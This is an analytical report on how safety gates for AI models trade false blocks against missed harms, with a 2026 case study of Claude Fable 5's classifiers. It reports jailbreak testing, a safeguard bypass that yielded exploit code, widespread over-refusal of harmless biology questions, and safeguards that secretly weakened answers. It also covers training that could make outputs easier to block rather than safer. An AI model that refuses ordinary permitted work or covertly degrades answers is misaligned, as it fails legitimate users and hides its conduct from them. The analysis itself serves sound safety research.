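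Allowed requests can lead to harm that nobody connects with the service. Suppose the million-request service uses setting A, and reviewers correctly judge that 90 of the blocked requests were harmful. Investigators trace two crimes to requests that the gate allowed. If they trace one missed harm in five, the gate missed 10 harmful requests and caught 90% of the total. If they trace only one in 100, the gate missed 200 and caught 31%. The service's records are the same in both cases. This is an identification problem in Manski's sense, so collecting more records of the same kind wouldn't solve it.

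A service can learn more by letting a random sample of blocked requests through. A 1% sample under setting A would release about 41 requests, about one of them harmful. At R = 1,000, that harm would far outweigh the 40 or so false blocks avoided, so the information would have to be worth the difference. A service might accept this for insults, but few people would accept it for requests about biological weapons. The service would also learn little unless someone could trace what users did next.

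A developer who counts every block as a harm prevented will overestimate the benefits of blocking, because some attackers get the same help elsewhere. The harm from wrongly blocking people is also hard to observe, since a harmless user may give up on something important without telling anyone. If the developer retrains the gate using past blocks as examples of harmful requests, the gate's mistakes will become part of the training data.

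### Training against over-refusal

When Lu and colleagues trained models to refuse harmful prompts, the models also refused more harmless lookalikes. Partway through training, one small model had about a 10% chance of refusing even a question about how hurricanes form. The researchers propose that models process the two kinds of prompt very similarly internally, so training on one affects the other. They added an earlier training stage that pushes the model's internal representations of the two kinds apart.

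Safety training often uses example answers that begin with a stock apology and then explain why the request is harmful. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) removed the apology and kept the explanation. A Llama-3.1-8B model trained this way explained how to blow up a balloon but warned against blowing up a house, while one trained with the apologies refused both requests.

FalseReject provides about 15,000 training prompts, paired with answers that distinguish a safe reading of the question from a dangerous one. One language model wrote prompts that looked harmful, another judged whether they were, and the first revised them in response. The table compares models trained with and without each method.

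| Method and model | Harmless prompts answered | Harmful prompts answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, Llama-3-8B | 45% → 65% | 5.3% → 4.4% |
| Lu and colleagues, Llama-3-8B | 59% → 85% | 7% → 9% |
| Lu and colleagues, Qwen-2.5-7B | 34% → 71% | 5% → 6% |
| Lu and colleagues, Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 72% → 83% | 28% → 19% |
| Kim and Kim, Llama-3.1-8B | 39% → 71% | 2% → 6% |
| Kim and Kim, Mistral-7B | 49% → 75% | 0% → 6% |

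The harmless prompts come from OR-Bench in the first four rows and from XSTest in the last two. The harmful prompts also differ between studies, so the table can't show which method is best. Within each row, over-refusal fell by much more than harmful compliance rose, and in two cases harmful compliance fell too. The models therefore got better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones, not just less strict. But these models are small by current standards, and the gains may not carry over to the most capable systems. General ability also declined slightly in the work by Lu and colleagues.

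Another weakness of the FalseReject results is that the scoring counts a cautious, partial answer as a success for both harmless and harmful prompts, so a model that answered everything this way would get a perfect score on both. Because the training examples teach a cautious style, some of the improvement may come from the scoring. Some developers now train models to give safe partial answers instead of refusing.

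A small rise in harmful compliance can outweigh a large fall in over-refusal. Kim and Kim's training reduced Mistral-7B's refusals of harmless lookalikes by 24 percentage points and raised its harmful compliance by 4.5 points, each averaged over two test sets. In the million-request example, 100 requests are harmful. If one in 200 harmless requests is a lookalike and the same changes hold, the training would prevent about 1,200 false blocks and add 4.5 missed harms, so it would be worthwhile only if R were below about 267. If every harmless request were a lookalike, as on the test sets, that limit would be about 53,000.

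## Choices between blocking and allowing

A gate that can only block or allow risks wrongly blocking or wrongly allowing every doubtful request. Many gates can now instead send the request to a person or a stronger classifier, give part of the answer, or pass the request to a weaker model. Developers can also gather more information about the user before deciding.

### When to refer a case

In 1970 the computer scientist C. K. Chow worked out when a classifier should decline to decide. As *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* explains, Chow gave each referral a fixed cost and referred a case whenever deciding it would have a higher expected cost. For a gate, let c be the cost of referring one request, measured in false blocks, and assume that whoever receives it always decides correctly. If the request has probability p of being harmful, allowing it costs pR on average, blocking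 it costs 1 − p, and referring it costs c. Referral is cheaper than allowing when p is above c/R, and cheaper than blocking when p is below 1 − c. The rule therefore has two thresholds:

**allow when p < c/R, block when p > 1 − c, and refer in between**

When the two errors are equally bad, the thresholds are c and 1 − c, as in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020). If c is above R/(1 + R), referral is never worthwhile.

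Suppose R is 1,000 and a referral costs a twentieth of a false block, so c is 0.05. The thresholds are 0.005% and 95%.

| Chance of harm | Cost of allowing | Cost of referring | Cost of blocking | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.01 | 0.05 | 1.00 | Allow |
| 0.02% | 0.20 | 0.05 | 1.00 | Refer |
| 2% | 20 | 0.05 | 0.98 | Refer |
| 99% | 990 | 0.05 | 0.01 | Block |

Without referral, the single threshold would be about 0.1%, so the gate would allow the second request and block the third.

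In the million-request example, the service could refer all of the roughly 50,100 requests that setting B flags. The referrals would cost about 2,500 and the one missed harm 1,000, for a total of about 3,500, compared with 14,000 for setting A and 51,000 for setting B. At R = 10,000, referral would cost about 12,500, still far less than either setting. People who disagree about R could therefore agree on referral, if the service had the capacity to check 50,100 cases.

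Real reviewers make mistakes, which matter a great deal when R is high. If the reviewer misses one harmful request in ten, referring a request costs 0.05 + 0.1 × pR, and the upper threshold falls from 95% to about 0.9%. The best policy is then to block the 4,090 requests that A flags, 2.2% of which are harmful, and refer the 46,000 that only B flags. This costs about 8,200, compared with 13,400 for referring everything that B flags.

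Chow's rule also depends on accurate probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that the rule no longer gives the best balance between errors and referrals when the estimates of p are wrong, and proposes separate thresholds for each class of case. If the costs are unknown too, *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) suggests setting two limits on referral rates and deriving both thresholds from them. This has the same weakness as an error cap, because each limit implies a view about costs.

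### Sending doubtful cases to a stronger classifier

A referral can go to another classifier instead of a person. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) describes Anthropic's successor to its 2025 filters, in which a classifier that uses little compute screens every conversation and sends suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier. Many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because they only trigger another check.

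In an intermediate version, the team set the first classifier's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from internal testing, which sent about 10% of traffic to the second classifier. They set the second classifier's threshold so that, on its own, it would flag 0.1% of WildChat conversations.

In the final version, the first stage is a probe that reads the protected model's internal activity. During a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of conversations to a second classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of all conversations. The final score for a doubtful conversation weights the probe at 55% and the second classifier at 45%, partly because the two tend to make different mistakes.

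| System | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per million attack attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads request and answer together | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Intermediate two-stage version | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Final two-stage version | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

There is strong evidence that the final version uses less computing power, but weaker evidence that it protects better. Testers found one serious weakness in it in about 198,000 attempts. Even if the final version were only as secure as the intermediate one, they would have had about a 48% chance of finding one or none. No tester got answers to all eight target questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

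A second stage reviews only what the first stage passes on, so it can't catch what the first stage misses. It also adds delay. For some higher-risk uses of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI pauses an answer when the model's internal activity suggests that harmful content may follow, and resumes it only if a second check finds nothing wrong. A harmless user whose answer is paused can therefore wait a few moments instead of losing the whole answer.

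### Partial answers

Some requests are *dual use*, meaning the answer could serve both legitimate and harmful ends. A general answer to such a request may be safe even if a detailed one isn't. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to use this middle option. OpenAI's earlier model o3 had learned either to comply or to refuse, depending on the user's apparent intent. It fully answered a technical question about igniting fireworks material from a distance, but refused a more suspiciously worded request for the same information. GPT-5 withheld the specifications and suggested safety standards and manufacturers' data instead.

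The new method, *safe-completions*, scores each training answer from 0 to 1 for helpfulness and for safety, then multiplies the scores:

**reward = helpfulness × safety**

A seriously dangerous answer has a safety score of 0, so it earns no reward however helpful it is. A safe but unhelpful refusal might earn 0.1, and a safe general answer 0.6. Explaining a refusal or suggesting a safe alternative also counts as helpful. Minor violations get intermediate safety scores, so the reward still involves a trade-off between safety and helpfulness. A fully helpful answer with a safety score of 0.7 would earn more than the safe general answer, so whoever designs the safety scale is judging how bad a minor violation is compared with a less helpful answer.

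To test the method, OpenAI trained two versions of a model similar to its o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. It gave them about 9,000 prompts on sensitive subjects from real ChatGPT traffic, collected four answers to each, and had a language model grade the answers. It also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking.

| Apparent intent | Safety, controlled test | Helpfulness, controlled test | Safety, GPT-5 Thinking compared with o3 |
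|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | About the same | Slightly better | Better |
| Dual use | Better | Slightly better | 9 points better |
| Malicious | About the same | More than 1 point better on a scale of 1 to 4 | 10 points better |

The controlled test is better evidence than the comparison between GPT-5 Thinking and o3, because those two models differed in many other ways. The large gain in helpfulness on malicious prompts comes partly from the scoring scale, on which a bare refusal earned 1 point and general safety advice earned 2. Human reviewers, who saw 2,000 of the prompts and judged safety for themselves, broadly agreed with the automatic grading. In the controlled test, they rated 90% of the new version's answers safe, compared with 87% for the version trained to refuse. They found the new version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

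GPT-5 Thinking's remaining mistakes were also less serious than o3's. On 620 prompts related to dangerous biology, the graders rated 14.7% of its unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

A partial answer may still help an attacker. Suppose it is 30% as bad for a harmless user as a refusal, and gives an attacker 1% as much help as a full answer. At R = 1,000, partial answers are the best choice when the chance of harm is between about 0.03% and 6.5%. If they give an attacker 10% as much help, the upper limit falls to about 0.7%, and refusal is better above that.

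*ALTSTEER* (Kwon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) measures this problem with a *leakage rate*, the share of offered alternatives that contain something unsafe. If a model offered alternatives in 80% of its answers and 5% of those leaked, 4% of all its answers would contain an unsafe alternative. Answers that are safe separately can also be dangerous together, and OpenAI's list of threats it plans for includes people combining permitted steps from several sessions or accounts.

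### Fewer borderline answers

How a model writes its answers affects how often a filter checking them makes mistakes. *Don't Walk the Line* (Ball and Haupt, 2025) argues that training a model to get past the filter can push its answers close to the filter's threshold, where the expected cost is highest. If wrongly blocking an answer costs 1 and wrongly allowing one costs 1,000 (R = 1,000), an answer at the 0.1% threshold has an expected cost of about 1 whether the filter blocks or allows it. An answer with a 0.001% chance of being harmful has an expected cost of only 0.01 if the filter allows it, as does an answer with a 99% chance if the filter blocks it.

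The training method *Boundary Guidance* rewards a model for helpful answers that a filter can classify with confidence. Researchers used it to train four models with up to 14 billion parameters and tested each together with a filter. Average harmfulness fell for all four, from 0.19 to 0.04 in one case. Helpfulness rose significantly for two and did not change significantly for the other two. When the reward depended only on the filter's confidence, the smallest model began refusing almost everything.

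In the main version of the reward, if u is the helpfulness score and t is the filter's estimate of the chance that the answer is unsafe, the reward is u + t when t is at least 0.5 and u − t otherwise. An answer that is certainly unsafe therefore earns one point more than an equally helpful answer that is certainly safe. The filter would keep the unsafe answer from reaching users or raising the harmfulness score, so some of the measured improvement could come from answers that are easier to block rather than safer. A model that improved in this way could be dangerous if someone removed the filter. The reward also treats wrongly blocking and wrongly allowing as equally bad, although Ball and Haupt say that developers who know the relative costs can include them.

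### Verified access

Sometimes the best way to resolve a doubtful request is to find out who sent it. Suppose a service receives 10,000 requests for code that demonstrates a software flaw. Security professionals send 9,900 of them and attackers send 100, and the requests look identical. If wrongly allowing an attacker's request is 50 times as bad as wrongly blocking a professional's, allowing everything is as bad as 5,000 wrongful blocks, while blocking everything results in 9,900.

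Now suppose the service verifies identities, and verified users send 9,000 of the legitimate requests and 5 of the harmful ones. Only about 0.06% of requests from verified users are harmful, compared with 9.5% of the rest. The threshold is about 2%, so the service should allow requests from verified users and block the others. The total cost falls to 1,150, from 900 false blocks and 5 missed harms. Verification therefore justifies looser restrictions for verified users and stricter ones for everyone else, including professionals who can't or won't apply.

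OpenAI began a pilot of this kind in February 2026, described in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). In April, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described the approach as a shift from restricting what models do to checking who uses them. In OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), the standard model refuses to write an exploit for a published flaw, while the version for verified users writes one. That version refuses to run the exploit against a live website, but the specialised GPT-5.5-Cyber runs it.

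OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced the programme's two main tiers in August. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders general-purpose models with looser safeguards, and Daybreak Red gives them specialised models. On a test of advanced cybersecurity requests, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with standard access and 2.0% with Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% with Red. Blue makes more difference to ordinary defensive work. With GPT-6 Astra, it raised the completion rate for code that demonstrates a flaw from 2.4% to 92%. Shao's *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (2026) reported that OpenAI added GPT-6 Cyber in November, at first for a small number of approved customers.

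Anthropic's Mythos 5 was the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted, so the difference between the two products was largely a difference in the gate. Its successor, Claude Mythos 5.2, is available to vetted cybersecurity defenders and life scientists. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, updated in October 2026, has three tiers:

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Target review time |
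|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Individuals and organisations | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attack tests and exploit development | Organisations, up to 75 users | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attack tests of critical infrastructure | Organisations, up to 25 users | None |

Some activities, such as extortion and the mass destruction of data, are off limits in every tier.

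Verification burdens applicants even when it works. Applicants to Anthropic's programme may have to show government identification and take a live selfie, and most must let the company retain their data. Free users can't join, and independent researchers can't go beyond the first tier. A small testing firm may need a year-old business registration and two certified testers to reach the second tier. For individual access, OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber common issues and troubleshooting* lists a paid plan and a hardware security key among the requirements, and Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that applicants go through a government ID check. An unpaid volunteer who maintains important software could qualify for either company's programme but still find these demands too great. Attackers may steal a verified account, which is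 one reason for the security keys.

### Judging accounts instead of requests

A single flagged request is weak evidence, but several from the same account can be strong. Setting B flags 99% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones, so each flag multiplies the odds of harm by about 20. If one user in 10,000 is an attacker who sends only harmful requests, and false alarms are independent, the chance that a user is an attacker is about 0.2% after one flag, 4% after two in a row, 44% after three and 94% after four.

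False alarms are rarely independent, because people often ask repeatedly about the same subjects. If one harmless user in 100 is a chemist whose requests have a 50% chance of being flagged, a user with four flags in a row has only about a 13% chance of being an attacker. Most of the harmless users with four flags are chemists. An account-level threshold can therefore turn repeated small errors into a large one unless the developer allows for differences between users.

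According to OpenAI's developer documentation for GPT-5, if an organisation's requests repeatedly reach a high level of risk, OpenAI returns errors and sends a warning. If the requests continue past a time limit, usually seven days, the organisation loses access. A company that builds on OpenAI's models can attach an identifier to each of its users, so that OpenAI can block one person rather than the whole company. OpenAI can't currently unblock an identifier, so a mistaken block is very serious for the person affected.

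Milder responses are possible too. OpenAI may delay a suspicious user's answers while it runs more checks. For accounts it considers higher risk, it can make GPT-6 Astra refuse most dual-use cybersecurity requests that the model would normally allow. This fits the expected-cost rule, because the same request is more likely to be harmful if it comes from a suspicious account. But combining evidence across requests requires the company to link a person's requests over time, which reduces privacy, and attackers can avoid this by spreading their requests over many accounts.

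### Falling back to a weaker model

With *fallback*, the gate sends a flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 answered flagged requests about certain topics in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, according to Security Point Break's *Anthropic puts Mythos on a leash* (2026). Anthropic later sent biology requests to Opus 5. In a passage quoted by IntuitionLabs, it described Opus 5 as capable but less able in biology than Fable 5. Anthropic has also changed how many requests it diverts.

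Falling back to a weaker model lowers the cost of a false block, since a harmless user still gets an answer. Suppose the cost ratio R is 1,000 when the gate refuses requests, and a fallback is a tenth as bad for a harmless user as a refusal. R then rises to 10,000, and the threshold falls from about 0.1% to 0.01%. The table shows total costs for the million requests, where one unit is the cost of refusing one harmless request, assuming the weaker model gives attackers no useful help.

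| | Refusal | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Setting A | 14,000 | 10,400 |
| Setting B | 51,000 | 6,000 |

A is better if blocked requests are refused, but B is better if they are diverted to a fallback. With fallback, preventing one more missed harm means diverting about 5,110 harmless requests. Diverting them does as much damage as 511 refusals, which is less than the missed harm would do. A stricter threshold is therefore justified when a false block does less damage.

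Users who make harmless requests can still end up worse off as a group. Moving from A with refusals to B with fallback raises the number of harmless requests affected from 4,000 to 50,000, and the total cost to these users from 4,000 to 5,000. B with fallback is better overall only because it misses nine fewer harms.

In this example, the stricter setting is right only if falling back to a weaker model does less than about 20% of the harm that a refusal does to a legitimate user. That is plausible for a student with a basic chemistry question, which a weaker model can probably answer just as well. It is much less plausible for an engineer who needs the strongest model to find a flaw before an attacker does. The weaker model also has to give attackers no more than about 8% of the harmful help that the stronger model would. Otherwise, B with fallback would be worse than A with refusals.

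## Claude Fable 5: a safety margin set, widened and narrowed in 2026

Between June and September 2026, Anthropic repeatedly changed the gate on Claude Fable 5 and publicly explained most of the changes. Much of the argument was about the gate's *safety margin*, the probably harmless requests it blocks on purpose so that it misses fewer harmful ones. Anthropic changed how much the gate blocked by moving the threshold, building a better classifier, and redefining what the gate should stop, sometimes at the same time.

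### The launch on 9 June

Anthropic had restricted an earlier model of the same class, Mythos Preview, to selected organisations. Fable 5 was the first it offered to the general public. Anthropic ran classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and *distillation* (training a rival model on another model's answers). Flagged requests went to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, and users saw a notice.

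Earlier Claude models blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. With Fable 5, most requests about biology or chemistry fell back to Opus 4.8. Anthropic was worried about well-resourced attackers and about how good the model had become at real scientific work. In one test, models of this class outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. That skill is useful for gene therapy but could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

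Anthropic acknowledged that the safeguards were too broad. It said in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it launched with them because waiting for more precise classifiers would have delayed general access by weeks or months.

Fallbacks occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions, but that figure is hard to compare with an ordinary false-block rate. If 5% of sessions had a fallback and every session had 20 requests, the gate could have diverted anywhere from 0.25% to 5% of requests. If 3% of sessions were about biology and all of them fell back, the total could still be under 5%, even though biologists could hardly use the model.

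Complaints began at once. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that a writer asked Fable "What is protein?" the day after launch and was downgraded to Opus 4.8, though the same question got a normal answer within days. A developer complained to Anthropic that Fable 5 failed on a security review it had suggested itself. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Andrej Karpathy, who had just joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

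*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small outside test, used 120 harmless multiple-choice questions from a standard academic test set, 15 on each of eight subjects. Fable's gate blocked 43 of them, while Opus 4.8 answered all 120.

| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
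| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics, philosophy, econometrics | 0 each |

With so few questions, the gap between high-school biology and virology could be chance, but nothing in the results suggests that the gate ranked biology questions by danger. If it didn't, a higher threshold would have let through virology questions along with those about natural selection and giraffes, and only a better classifier could have separated them. The gate also allowed every question about computer security, which suggests that it screened for hacking tasks rather than facts about hacking.

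No plausible cost ratio justifies blocking high-school biology for its own sake. Suppose a diverted question costs a student ten cents, and one such question in ten million comes from someone building a weapon. Blocking is then worthwhile only if answering that one question would do more than $1 million of damage, which is hard to believe when the answer is in every textbook. Anthropic's choice was between releasing a crude filter and waiting for a better one.

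*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the system card*, an essay defending the company, argues that the practical alternative to falling back to Opus 5% of the time was using Opus all the time. The better biology classifier arrived about eight weeks after launch. If Anthropic had waited for it, users would have gone without Fable in every session until then, instead of in fewer than one in 20, but waiting would also have prevented any harm from attacks that the gate missed. Many critics would have preferred an immediate launch with a narrower gate. That would have meant fewer false blocks and probably more missed harms, so whether it was better depends on R.

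Anthropic published more about false blocks than about missed harms. One outside partner sent Fable 5 harmful requests about cyberattacks, with and without 30 public jailbreak techniques, and it complied with none of them. Anthropic didn't give the number of requests in its launch announcement, and showing that the miss rate was below 1% would take about 300 requests without a failure. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, which is one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. However, the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test.

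### Difficulties for independent testers

Fallbacks made it hard for outsiders to tell which model they were measuring. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that Anthropic's own apps automatically sent flagged prompts to Opus 4.8. Its coding tool, Claude Code, recorded the switch in a separate log, not in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to learn which model had done each task. Most testers used the API, which returned a refusal for flagged prompts unless they had turned on fallback.

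The effect on scores can be large. Digital Applied (2026), citing Anthropic's system card, reports that 20.9% of Fable 5's trials on the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench fell back to Opus 4.8 partway through. Suppose a model solves 80% of tasks, its fallback solves 60%, and the gate flags 20.9% of tasks at random. The measured score is about 76% if the fallback finishes the flagged tasks and about 63% if they count as failures.

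Results for the next version, Fable 5.1, give a rough idea of how much the gate lowers performance in practice. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the model scores 55.8% on a later version of Terminal-Bench, while Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards, scores 60.9%.

The right threshold also differs between the apps and the API. A fallback does less damage to a harmless user than a refusal, so a threshold that suits the apps will be too strict for developers who get refusals. The outside test also found that a single refusal can halt a larger job that several AI agents are working on together.

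### The hidden limits

Fable 5 had a fourth set of safeguards, which Anthropic described in its 319-page system card but left out of the launch announcement. These covered requests about building the most advanced language models, such as designing the systems that train them. Anthropic would make Fable less effective at these tasks without telling the user, instead of passing the requests to Opus. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) reproduces the original passage from the system card.

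Anthropic feared speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that a spokesperson later added a national security reason, saying the company didn't want foreign adversaries to use Claude to improve their chips. Critics objected to both the secrecy and the restriction. Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast.ai, argued that the restriction widened the imbalance of power, because Anthropic could still use its best model for the research it was hindering elsewhere.

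Anthropic changed the policy the day after launch. Flagged requests would now fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice, and a spokesperson apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes a statement from Anthropic's developer account explaining the original choice. The account said that users can probe a visible safeguard, so making it robust takes time, while hidden safeguards can have a narrower target and cause very few false blocks. In the full statement, copied by frb1 in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, Anthropic also warned that visible safeguards are easier to work around, so keeping them robust would mean more false blocks until the classifiers improved.

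The reasoning is sound but incomplete. Attackers can see from a visible notice whether each attempt has worked, so they can keep rewording a request until the notice stops appearing. Suppose that R is 1,000, so the threshold is about 0.1%, and that probing lets attackers make a request look a tenth as likely to be harmful. To stop the same requests, the gate now has to block at about 0.01%. Anyone who saw only the new threshold would infer that R was 10,000, even though nobody's view of the costs had changed. A wide safety margin may therefore reflect doubts about the classifier rather than a high estimate of the harm.

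But hidden blocks do more damage to each person affected. In a million requests, 0.03% is 300. If visible limits diverted 3,000 harmless requests instead, users would still be better off if a hidden block was more than ten times as bad as a visible one. That seems plausible, since a researcher might spend days relying on a deliberately weakened answer, while someone who sees a notice can use another model. Secrecy also harms people whose requests are never blocked, because they can't rule out that their answers were weakened. And users can't report false blocks they don't know about, so the developer learns less about its errors.

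Anthropic's statement gave no figure for the expected increase in false blocks. The essay on silent safeguards also asks why the company didn't hide its cybersecurity and biology safeguards, if hiding safeguards makes them stronger and the dangers in those two areas are greater.

### The export-control order

On 12 June, three days after launch, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order barred foreign nationals from using the models, inside or outside the United States. Because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, the company suspended both models for everyone.

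The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had bypassed one of Fable's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code demonstrating how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic then tested other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had exposed only routine defensive work.

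There was still reason for concern. Anthropic itself said that Mythos 5 could find and exploit vulnerabilities more effectively than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 is the same model with stricter safeguards, so any gap in them matters. Anthropic's tests are good evidence that what the Amazon researchers obtained was harmless, but weaker evidence about what a determined attacker might have obtained by developing the method further. Anthropic reports that government testers examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

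On 26 June, the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) also reports this figure. Anthropic acknowledged the new classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but didn't publish how many more.

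This was mostly a move towards stricter blocking, though it involved retraining the classifier rather than just changing the threshold. The change is hard to justify by the harm from this one technique. If attackers could get the same help from weaker models, each missed case did almost no damage, so R was close to zero and even a few extra false blocks were too many. The change makes more sense if the technique might have led to something worse.

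It also makes sense if Anthropic allowed for the possibility of another suspension. Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days. At a fallback rate of 5% of sessions, users would lose as many Fable sessions in 380 days. A company that expects one publicised bypass to shut down its service has a much higher private cost ratio than the direct harm alone would justify, like the regulator who fears blame for approving a bad drug.

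### Four categories of cyber use

After the relaunch, Anthropic published a list of what its cybersecurity classifiers should and shouldn't stop.

| Category | Examples | Treatment in July |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block all |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised attack tests, writing exploits, finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find | Block until the company can better identify legitimate users |
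| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding vulnerabilities that other tools can find | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, fixing known flaws, analysing logs | Allow, apart from mistakes |

The categories roughly follow the two costs in R. Prohibited tasks help attackers far more than they help defenders. High-risk tasks are useful to both, and a legitimate request differs from a criminal one in who is asking and with whose permission. Low-risk tasks mostly help defenders.

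The safety margin overlaps considerably with the low-risk category. Anthropic would prefer to allow many low-risk requests, but it blocks a large fraction of them because the classifier can't always distinguish them from high-risk ones. Suppose one in 500 requests that look low-risk is really high-risk. Blocking them all is right if R is above 499, even though 499 of every 500 blocks are mistakes. Adding a further margin because the harm would be terrible would count the harm twice, as with Tetenov's weight K. A margin for attackers who disguise their requests would not, because it corrects an estimate of the risk that would otherwise be too low.

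A wide margin also makes many jailbreaks less harmful, because they get only slightly past the gate and unlock tasks that were probably safe anyway. Anthropic thought all the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by then were of this minor kind.

Anthropic also drafted a scale from 0 to 4 for the severity of jailbreaks. The score depends on how much a jailbreak adds to the tools an attacker already has, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily people can find it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools normally scores 0, whatever the other factors are. For example, a jailbreak that revealed the Log4Shell flaw just before it became public in December 2021 would have been serious, but the same output today would score 0 because every scanner detects the flaw. The Amazon bypass would probably also score 0. Wrongly allowing an output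 therefore does less harm as other tools catch up, and a threshold that was right at launch can become too strict within months.

### The August biology update

On 7 August, Anthropic announced a new classifier that had cut biology-related fallbacks across its products by about 85% in testing. Users could now ask Fable 5 to explain lab results, discuss symptoms or help with coursework, and doctors could get more help with clinical questions. Constantin (2026) noted in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that dual-use work such as virology and toxicology stayed off limits. Anthropic acknowledged that the model still wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development.

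Anthropic described both a better classifier and a less restrictive boundary. It rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted internal and external experts, created new training data and retrained the classifier. Part of the change was therefore a new definition of what to block. At launch, Anthropic had intended to stop nearly all biology questions, so a classifier that flagged one about giraffes was working as designed. Some of the 85% came from the new definition, and the rest from more accurate classification or a looser threshold. The announcement doesn't separate these effects.

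It also does not give the share of harmful requests that the gate missed before and after the update. Anthropic reported only that it had checked that the new classifier would still "generally" flag harmful and dual-use research content. Without those figures, nobody outside Anthropic can calculate the cost ratio the decision implied. Suppose the old classifier diverted 100,000 harmless requests in some period and the new one diverts 15,000.

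| Extra missed harms under the new classifier | The update is worthwhile if |
|---|---|
| 0 | R has any value |
| 1 | R is below 85,000 |
| 10 | R is below 8,500 |
| 100 | R is below 850 |

In this R, a false block is an unnecessary fallback, not a refusal. If the new classifier misses no more than the old one, the update is an improvement whatever R someone uses, but someone who fears a catastrophe from biological weapons could reasonably oppose it if it misses even ten more. Anthropic justified the original strictness by saying that misuse in biology could be catastrophic, which implies a very high R, so the size of any increase in misses matters a great deal.

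People are also more likely to report a mistaken flag than a missed attack. Anthropic gives users several ways to report mistaken flags, and annoyed users have good reason to use them, but an attacker who gets through will want to keep quiet. Anthropic also runs a reporting programme for people who find cybersecurity jailbreaks, but its reports show what skilled testers can do rather than how often real attackers succeed.

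Even the 85% figure has two meanings. In August it was the fall in all biology-related fallbacks. In September, Anthropic described it as the fall in how often the safeguards flagged harmless questions about basic biology and medicine. Suppose that, of 100 fallbacks at launch, 90 were for basic questions and 10 were for research questions, and that the gate still diverts all the research questions. Under the August definition, 15 fallbacks would remain, five of them for basic questions. Under the September definition, 23 or 24 would remain.

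### Fable 5.1 and 5.2

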